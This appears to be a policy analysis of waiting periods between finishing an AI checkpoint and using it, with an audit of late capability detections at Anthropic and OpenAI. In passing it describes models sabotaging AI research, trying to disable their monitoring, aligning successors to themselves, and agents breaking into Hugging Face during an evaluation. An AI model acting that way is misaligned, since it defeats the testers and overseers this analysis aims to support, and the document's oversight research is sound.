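Testing more often won't help if the window is shorter than the developer's response time. But developers decide when people start using their models, so they can lengthen the window by waiting. In late 2026 several people proposed requiring developers to wait a set number of days after finishing a checkpoint before using it, at least for the most worrying purposes.

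### What a wait does to the window

Suppose that a rule requires a wait of W days between finishing a checkpoint and using it. A window that would have been shorter than W now lasts W days, and a longer one stays as it was. If S is the length without the rule:

window with the wait = max(S, W)

This assumes the window opens when the developer finishes the checkpoint. If tests on an earlier checkpoint could have revealed the capability, the window is even longer.

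The rule makes the most difference for capabilities that emerge quickly. If windows follow an exponential distribution with a mean of six months, 28% of them last less than two months. A 60-day wait lengthens all of those to two months and doesn't change the rest. The average window rises only from 6 months to 6.3, but the wait eliminates the very short windows that periodic tests usually miss. If progress doubles in speed and the mean falls to three months, the same wait lengthens 49% of windows. The minimum stays at 60 days however fast AI improves.

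A long enough wait can also remove length bias. In the earlier example with 12-month and 2-month windows, perfect quarterly tests catch all the slow capabilities and two thirds of the fast ones. With a 90-day wait, they catch all the fast ones too.

But to have time to respond to the capabilities it catches, the developer needs to start testing on the first day of the wait. Suppose responding takes two months and windows average six months. Perfect quarterly tests on fixed dates find 56% of capabilities early enough. Adding a 60-day wait doesn't raise this figure, because a test partway through the wait leaves less than 60 days to respond. A 90-day wait raises it to only 68%. If the developer instead tests each checkpoint as soon as it is finished, a 60-day wait leaves enough time to respond to everything the tests find. Even with a sensitivity of 70%, that single round catches 70% of capabilities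 in time, compared with 62% for monthly tests without a wait.

### The proposals of late 2026

Most of the proposals target recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at improving future models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the wait an experiment that may grow longer. Safety and security teams can use the model during the wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the announcement.

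In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a longer wait for the whole industry. One of his five principles for a federal law is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the clause, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, companies would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a significantly more capable model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

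*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version. The company sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and can then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait is over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The hash gives the wait a definite starting date, and the auditor can later use it to check that the model in use is the one the company filed. However, even a small change to the weights produces a new hash and starts a new wait. This could delay a patched version that the company had just trained to counter a harmful model already causing damage, so the auditor could authorise early use of a named checkpoint in an emergency.

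The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, proposes the longest wait. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow progress and delay the point at which models could sabotage AI research or align their successors to themselves.

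The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likes Amodei's idea but would add a condition. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), he proposes barring a company from using a model to build its successor until the public has been using that model for at least 90 days.

| Proposal | What it blocks | When the wait starts | Who oversees it | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
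| Anthropic, 14 days | Research to make future models more capable | End of training | Anthropic | Safety and security work |
| Amodei's law, 60 to 90 days at first | Research to make future models more capable | End of training | An agency that can lengthen the wait | Other uses |
| annawang, 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | Filing of the fingerprint | An auditor | Further training of the checkpoint, and approved emergency use |
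| AI Futures Project, about 9 months | AI research and development | End of training | The US government | Research with older models |
| Patel, 90 days | Building a successor | Public release | Anyone can check the release date | Public use |

A wait lengthens the window only for the uses it blocks. Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't stop an employee from misusing a new model for something other than AI research, and a model with unintended goals could still sabotage the safety work it is allowed to do. annawang's version covers more of these dangers, though it can't prevent harm during the tests. None of the proposals stops anyone from stealing the weights.

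### Comparing the waits with a 60-day response

Sixty days is a reasonable guess at how long a developer needs to finish its tests, interpret them and put safeguards in place. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects documented testing times. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks, and AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, has the same figure for substantially new systems. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 22 days after getting access. If tests take three to four weeks, 60 days leaves about a month for safeguards.

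The last column below applies each wait to the invented model from earlier, which finishes training in week 4 and reaches employees in week 6.

| Wait after training | Compared with a 60-day response | Earliest use for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 50 days too short | Week 6 (no change) |
| 14 days | 46 days too short | Week 6 (no change) |
| 60 days | Just long enough | Week 13 |
| 90 days | 30 days to spare | Week 17 |
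| 9 months | About 7 months to spare | Week 43 |

The two shortest waits make no difference here, because the company would have taken two weeks to give employees the model anyway. A 60-day wait allows only one round of tests, which has to start immediately. With a 90-day wait, the developer can start rounds on days 0, 15 and 30 and still have 60 days to respond to the last one. If each round has a 70% chance of catching a dangerous capability and misses are independent, the chance of missing it falls from 30% with one round to 2.7% with three.

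Under Patel's amendment, the company in the example couldn't use the model for AI research until week 28, which is 90 days after its public release in week 15. That is plenty of time to find a tendency to sabotage research. But the amendment adds no time to find a capability that criminals could misuse, since they would still get the model in week 15.

A short wait may still be useful if the developer is willing to extend it. Two weeks is enough for quick automated comparisons and some bottleneck tests, and if the results look bad, the company can keep the model out of use while it investigates. The wait only has to be long enough for the tests to show that something might be wrong. For a compulsory wait to work this way, someone must have the power to extend it for a particular model. Amodei's proposed law would give the government this power by letting it block internal deployments that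 pose an unacceptable risk.

### Why delaying training is different

When Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, it also delayed training its next models. Pretraining was due to start in November but will now start in January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic plans to use the time to improve the models' alignment and better protect their weights, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision.

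Delaying training by six weeks doesn't lengthen the window, even though it sounds like a bigger concession than 14 days. If the company in the example starts training six weeks late, the first capable checkpoint appears in week 6 instead of week 0, and employees get the model in week 12 instead of week 6, so the testers still have six weeks. A 60-day wait after training would give them nearly 13 weeks.

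The delay doesn't slow progress much either. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so training can use whatever the researchers learn before it starts.

A wait that blocks further training could even make testing harder. annawang decided against one partly because better methods would accumulate during the wait and then take effect all at once. The next model might then be much more capable than the last, with no version in between to test.

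The training delay can still help by shortening the response time. A developer that spends the six weeks building safeguards it would otherwise build after a bad test result might cut its response time from 60 days to 30. If windows average six months, the share that leave enough time to respond would then rise from 72% to 85%. How much Anthropic's delay shortens its response time depends on what its staff finish by January.

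Waiting periods slow progress more because they apply to every new model. The AI Futures Project modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days that starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. In the model, AI that could fully automate AI research arrived about two months later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work arrived 3.5 to 5 months later. With a 14-day wait that companies kept to throughout, the delays were about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

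Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best AI model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. These estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence that they are right because they come from the same model of AI progress.

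Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. This is a fair criticism of the wait as a way to slow AI down. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and four months may not be enough for that. But a rule that barely slowed AI development could still give testers 60 days with every new model.

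### The cost of waiting when rivals don't

A company that waits must do its research with older models. If models' time horizon doubles every four months, a model from two weeks ago has 92% of the newest model's horizon. One from 60 days ago has 71%, and one from nine months ago has only 21%. A leading company could therefore lose much of its advantage if it waited and its competitors did not. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

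A law that covered every American company would deal with most of the domestic problem, but not with China. If a 60-day wait delays automated AI research by two months and Chinese companies don't slow down, the wait uses up between a sixth and a third of the American lead. A nine-month wait could use up far more.

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and worse methods and models to steal. This is plausible as long as Chinese companies depend heavily on American work, but the Chinese slowdown probably wouldn't cancel out the whole American delay. Even with that slowdown, Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is much too short for that without an international agreement.

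Patel's amendment is hard to reconcile with this argument, since it gives rivals earlier access to the best American models. Patel suggests that public versions could refuse to do frontier AI research. That would make them less useful for building a successor directly, but a rival could still train its own model on the public versions' answers to other questions.

### Ways around the rule

Amodei's proposal applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's applies to models that advance the frontier. A company could try to avoid both proposals by making many improvements that are each too small to count.

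annawang's rule prevents this by comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait, so small improvements add up. The rule covers a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than that earlier model, whatever the company calls the new one. If a company says a model isn't covered and later finds that it is, it pays a penalty. There is also a minimum level of capability, so that the rule doesn't burden developers of harmless models.

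Developers might also file fewer checkpoints. If they had to stop training for 60 days after each filing, they would have a strong reason to file only the last one. annawang therefore lets training continue, so that developers can keep submitting and testing checkpoints.

A company that files nothing is harder to catch. The fingerprint shows whether a model matches one on the auditor's list, but a model the company never reported won't be on that list. Somebody would need to see which models employees are using, and the outside evaluators now working inside some companies are well placed to do that. They would also have to distinguish capabilities research from permitted safety work, which may be difficult when both involve the same code. A ban on all internal use is easier to check, though it is a greater burden on the company.

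The fingerprint also doesn't show what a model can do. A company could file it, leave the checkpoint untouched for 60 days, and learn nothing about the model's capabilities. A law would have to require both the wait and tests during it.

### Problems that take longer to appear

Some problems won't show up in a short test. annawang gives the examples of large groups of agents, very long tasks and models with memory, and suggests lengthening the wait as models improve.

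More computing power can sometimes make up for a short wait. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring about once every 100,000 hours of work. To have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, testers need about 300,000 hours. A thousand agents running at once would take 12.5 days, just within Anthropic's 14-day wait, while a hundred would take 125 days. But if the problem appears only after an agent has accumulated memories for a month, no number of agents will reveal it in two weeks.

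Running a thousand capable agents is also risky. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a long wait doesn't remove the need for a secure test environment.

Patel proposes letting the public find the problems. Ordinary users would try far more things in 90 days than any testing team could, and outsiders could study the model before it helped to build the next one. Brinton, who wants companies to use only public models for their own research, similarly argues that the delay before release reduces transparency and makes the AI race worse.

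### Releasing the model first

Patel's amendment could give the public access to a dangerous model. Patel doesn't propose releasing untested models, though, and says companies should first take the time to build safeguards against their use for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some people think the best internal models are already too dangerous to release even with safeguards. Patel replies that such a model is even more dangerous when a company uses it to build the next one. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents tampering with the next model's training.

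This argument works well for models that might act against their developers, but less well for misuse. A model that will help anybody make a biological weapon could be fairly safe when only a few hundred vetted researchers can use it, but disastrous if released to the public. The company's monitors could also be good at spotting tampering but unable to keep up with millions of users trying to evade them.

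Keeping a model private has its own drawback if the company continues to use it. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use, and gives the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months. Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help the company build the next one. Companies have to prepare filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers, and train the model for tasks such as designing slides.

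The amendment would give companies a reason to do that work quickly, but also to hurry the tests before release, since the 90 days don't start until the public has the model. A regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to wait 60 days for testing before anybody uses the model, and another 90 days after its release before it can help build a successor. Companies would then wait at least five months before using a new model for AI research, still four months less than the AI Futures Project proposed.

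## Checking a schedule against late and missed detections

Even if a developer chooses its triggers, intervals and waiting periods carefully, it still calculates its catch rate from estimated windows and sensitivities. Cancer screening programmes check their figures by counting interval cancers, which cause symptoms between appointments. An AI developer can similarly audit every dangerous capability it eventually learns about, whether through a test, an employee or a victim.

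### Dating a capability after the fact

An auditor needs four dates for each capability: when the earliest model had it, when the developer first had a test that could show it, when the developer recognised it, and when somebody first put the model to consequential use. Subtracting dates then gives two results:

detection lag = date of recognition − date of the earliest capable model

lead time = date of first use − date of recognition

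If the lead time is negative, the capability is a missed case.

Suppose a developer concludes on 10 May that its newest model can carry out serious cyberattacks. Its testers then check old checkpoints and find that the one from 1 March could already do so. On 1 April they had finished building the first test suite hard enough to show the capability. They ran it on 20 April and spent 20 days interpreting the results. The detection lag is 70 days, and the lead time is minus nine days because employees had been using the model since 1 May.

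The dates also show that the developer spent the first 31 of the 70 days without an adequate test, the next 19 waiting for the next round of testing, and the last 20 interpreting the results. Weekly rounds would have saved at most 19 days. That might have been enough to warn the company before employees got the model, but the other 51 days did not depend on the interval between tests.

When a patient is diagnosed with breast cancer between screenings, radiologists can check whether the tumour was visible on her previous mammogram. In the British study of these interval cancers, it was visible in more than half of cases, so the screening had at least a chance of finding those. An AI developer can similarly rerun its latest tests on the checkpoint that passed the previous round. If the checkpoint now fails, the earlier tests were too weak. If it passes even with much better elicitation, the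 capability probably appeared later, and a shorter interval might have helped.

The date of recognition is easy to manipulate. OpenAI staff saw warning signs about a month before the first alert in the Hugging Face incident, so an auditor could calculate two quite different lags from the same events. It is probably safest to use the day when someone with the power to restrict the model accepted the finding, and to list the date of the first recorded suspicion separately. A long gap between the two dates suggests a problem that changing the testing schedule can't fix.

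### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The best-documented possible late detection concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe the threshold to investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of those filings.

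Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, doesn't seem close to that. The other is to make as much progress across models in one year as it would make in two at the baseline pace.

Anthropic compares its pace with two baselines, the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI was helping much. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring more acceleration. On the last condition, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

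Cotra's tenfold estimate suggests that doubling progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### From "less than 2" to "met"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers its models up to 15 July. Anthropic said its leading indicators implied acceleration by less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

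The private version was less reassuring. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR read the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

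METR has a point. At 1.97 times the baseline pace, a company makes two years of baseline progress in 371 days, compared with 365 days at exactly twice the pace. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to detect that six-day difference. The choice of baseline matters far more. Anthropic may have had a relatively slow period before late 2025, and if its normal pace was 10% faster than estimated, the multiple falls from 1.97 to 1.79.

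In its review of 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that they had. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

Anthropic changed its account twice in about two weeks. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it admitted that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards, and said it might be about to meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that it didn't consider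 Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

### How late was the recognition?

The detection lag depends on when Anthropic's pace of progress actually doubled. The table shows the time from each possible date to the 10 November filing. Anthropic may have made its determination up to eight days before that.

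| When the pace doubled because of AI | Basis | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The start of the faster trend in METR's data | 12 to 13 months |
| 15 July 2026 or earlier | METR finds this plausible, but most of the researchers involved lean against it | At least 118 days |
| October 2026 | METR's judgement of the pace that month | 10 to 40 days |
| Not yet | Anthropic's uncertain view of its current models | None, because the determination came first |

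The longest lag is probably wrong. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so the pace may have doubled months before AI was responsible for much of the increase. The October 2026 date has more support. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company told investors four days later.

If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, only 30 days of the 118-day lag passed before it published its Risk Report. By then it already had the indicator from which METR derived 1.97. For the other 88 days, the company had evidence that it was close to the threshold but hadn't yet decided that it had met it. It probably spent some of that time collecting data from newer models. Even continuous testing could have removed no more than about a quarter of the lag.

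Anthropic's definition also makes it hard for an auditor to tell whether the company recognised the threshold late. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects the doubling. Because the company's own belief triggers the threshold, its lag is zero by definition, however long it took to form that belief. An auditor should therefore date the actual change of pace separately.

But the expectation clause is sensible for another reason. A model speeds up research only once researchers are using it, so consequential use has to begin before faster progress can appear in the data. If Anthropic waited to observe the doubling, its lead time would always be negative, so only a forecast could give it any advance warning. Zinner makes a similar point about benchmark trends, which show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished.

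### An earlier chance to notice

Anthropic had also reviewed this risk in February 2026, about four months after the faster trend began. The February Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. This argument relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model.

METR reviewed that report and thought the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly for an audit, the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to fully automate it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence showed that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in important fields by itself. METR also recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of AI progress.

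The scheduled February review took place while progress was speeding up, but it was a check for full automation, so holding it in January or March would have made no difference. It had low screening sensitivity to the kind of acceleration under way. By August, Anthropic was using leading indicators that came much closer to detecting that acceleration.

Even a well-designed review would have been unlikely to detect the change quickly. If Anthropic's scores on its benchmark index now rise by 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as before, they gain about 1.1 points a month more than they would have on the old trend. Individual models also score above or below the trend by chance. If differences of 5 points either way are common, a single new model can't clearly show the change until more than four months after it begins.

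Having more models to test shortens that delay, as does using an indicator that moves earlier, but retesting the same models every week doesn't. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now run far more. A company could count experiments per researcher every week and would see a jump long before the resulting models were finished. But ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful, so this indicator would give more false alarms.

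Public estimates of the speed-up rose in steps. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's estimate of 1.9. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so Anthropic was not alone in being slow to recognize the speed-up.

Other evidence was getting weaker at the same time. The August report also covered Model 2, an internal model stronger than anything Anthropic had released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as being less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests had saturated. Once a company's tests have saturated, an auditor shouldn't give it credit for continuing to run them.

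### OpenAI's warning about Astra

OpenAI handled uncertain evidence differently in the same month. On 7 August, when it couldn't yet rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it paused some work and slowed the model down, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). Four days later, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) also described tighter restrictions on testing Astra. This was a reasonable precaution, since OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company during a test.

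On 18 August OpenAI still called its evidence preliminary. It said it was securing its research environments and expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning. *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that the slowdown extended to the training of its most advanced models. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that a broad release was coming soon, but that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full capabilities.

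| Date | Anthropic's research threshold | OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest capable model | Disputed, perhaps by 15 July | Not public |
| First evidence close to the threshold | By 14 August | By 7 August |
| First restrictions in response | None announced with the determination | 7 August |
| Company says it has met the threshold | 10 November | 1 September |
| First consequential use | Before the speed-up could appear | Internal work had begun by 7 August, but not public use |

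OpenAI had a lead time of at least 25 days before the public could use Astra. For dangers that begin with internal use, it may have had none, because the internal work it paused must already have started. Its detection lag is unknown, because nobody has published which checkpoint could first have passed the August tests. OpenAI could find out by running those tests on its earlier checkpoints, if it kept them.

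Much of the difference comes from the two companies' rules for acting on uncertain evidence. OpenAI restricted Astra because it couldn't rule out the capability. Under the same rule, Anthropic would have acted when it privately admitted that the speed-up could plausibly exceed 2, and the lag from 15 July would have been 30 days instead of 118. If OpenAI had waited until it was convinced, its lead time would have been 25 days shorter.

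A company that acts on dangerous capabilities it can't rule out will have more false alarms. If the majority of researchers are right about the July models, an alarm at Anthropic in August would have been false, or at least a few months early. Such an error seems tolerable when the response is extra monitoring and a temporary pause, but much less so when it means stopping research for a year.

The comparison is also a little unfair to Anthropic. Testers can test a model's hacking skills before many people have used it, but the pace of research is a property of the whole company, so Anthropic could not have tested it before deployment. Anthropic had determined that the threshold was met, but on 10 November it was still evaluating what that implied, so the response time had only begun.

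### What an audit needs

An auditor first needs old checkpoints and the prompts, tools and computing budgets that testers originally used on them. The auditor can then run both the old tests and the latest ones on the same checkpoint. If only the latest tests find the capability, better methods explain the difference. Without the original set-up, nobody can tell whether the old tests were weak or the testers ran them badly.

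Outsiders can do this for public models, and Kinniment and colleagues used public models for their November update. For unreleased models, outsiders depend on the company. During their assessment of Anthropic, METR's staff neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models themselves, so they could assign dates to those models but couldn't retest them.

Incident reports can reveal failures that no test was designed to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure from the August Risk Report. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but they didn't run on a set of contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An auditor would date this missing safeguard the same way as a missed capability. The problem lasted eleven months, and the public learned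 of it about four months after it ended.

A company that reports late or missed detections can look worse than one that doesn't. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, and was more surprised that Anthropic chose to disclose them all. An audit that only counts published incidents would favor companies that don't disclose them, so someone outside the company has to be able to search its records.

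How much outsiders can check depends on the terms of their access. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed another part of the August report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any of it, although it redacted nothing. For the larger assessment in November, METR could disclose where redactions affected its conclusions. But the material it couldn't share included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its determination five days later. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

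Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a fair reason to withhold training methods but a weaker one to withhold dates, since a company could publish the four dates for each capability without explaining how it built the model. The company should also use one definition of each capability throughout, because an auditor who switched definitions halfway could create or hide a lag. Anthropic, for example, updated its research threshold between the February and August reports.

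Even a thorough audit will miss some cases, but comparing two separate searches can help estimate how many. Suppose retests of old checkpoints find six capabilities that a schedule missed, incident reports reveal four, and three are on both lists. The retests found three of the four in the incident reports, or 75%. If they found the same share of all missed capabilities, the total is six divided by 0.75, or eight. The two lists contain seven different capabilities, so one is probably still undiscovered. If both searches tend to overlook the same kinds of capability, the estimate is too low.

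### Why two cases can't give a rate

Two cases are too few to estimate how often developers recognise dangerous capabilities late. Anthropic may have been late, and OpenAI seems to have been early enough for public release. If these count as one late case out of two, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 1% to 99%.

The cases aren't a random sample either. The public knows about Anthropic's because the company was selling shares and had given METR access, and about OpenAI's because the company announced it. A capability that no one recognised would not have appeared in a filing or an announcement. Capabilities that develop slowly are also more likely to be noticed eventually, so the known cases have the same length bias as the tests.

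Estimating a useful detection rate requires many more cases. A developer would need to catch eight dangerous capabilities in a row to show with 95% confidence that its schedule catches at least two thirds of them, and 29 in a row to show that it catches at least 90%. A single company that encountered one dangerous capability every two years would need 58 years to collect 29 cases. Six such companies could do it in about ten years by pooling their records, provided they all dated their cases in the same way and included those that reflected badly on them.
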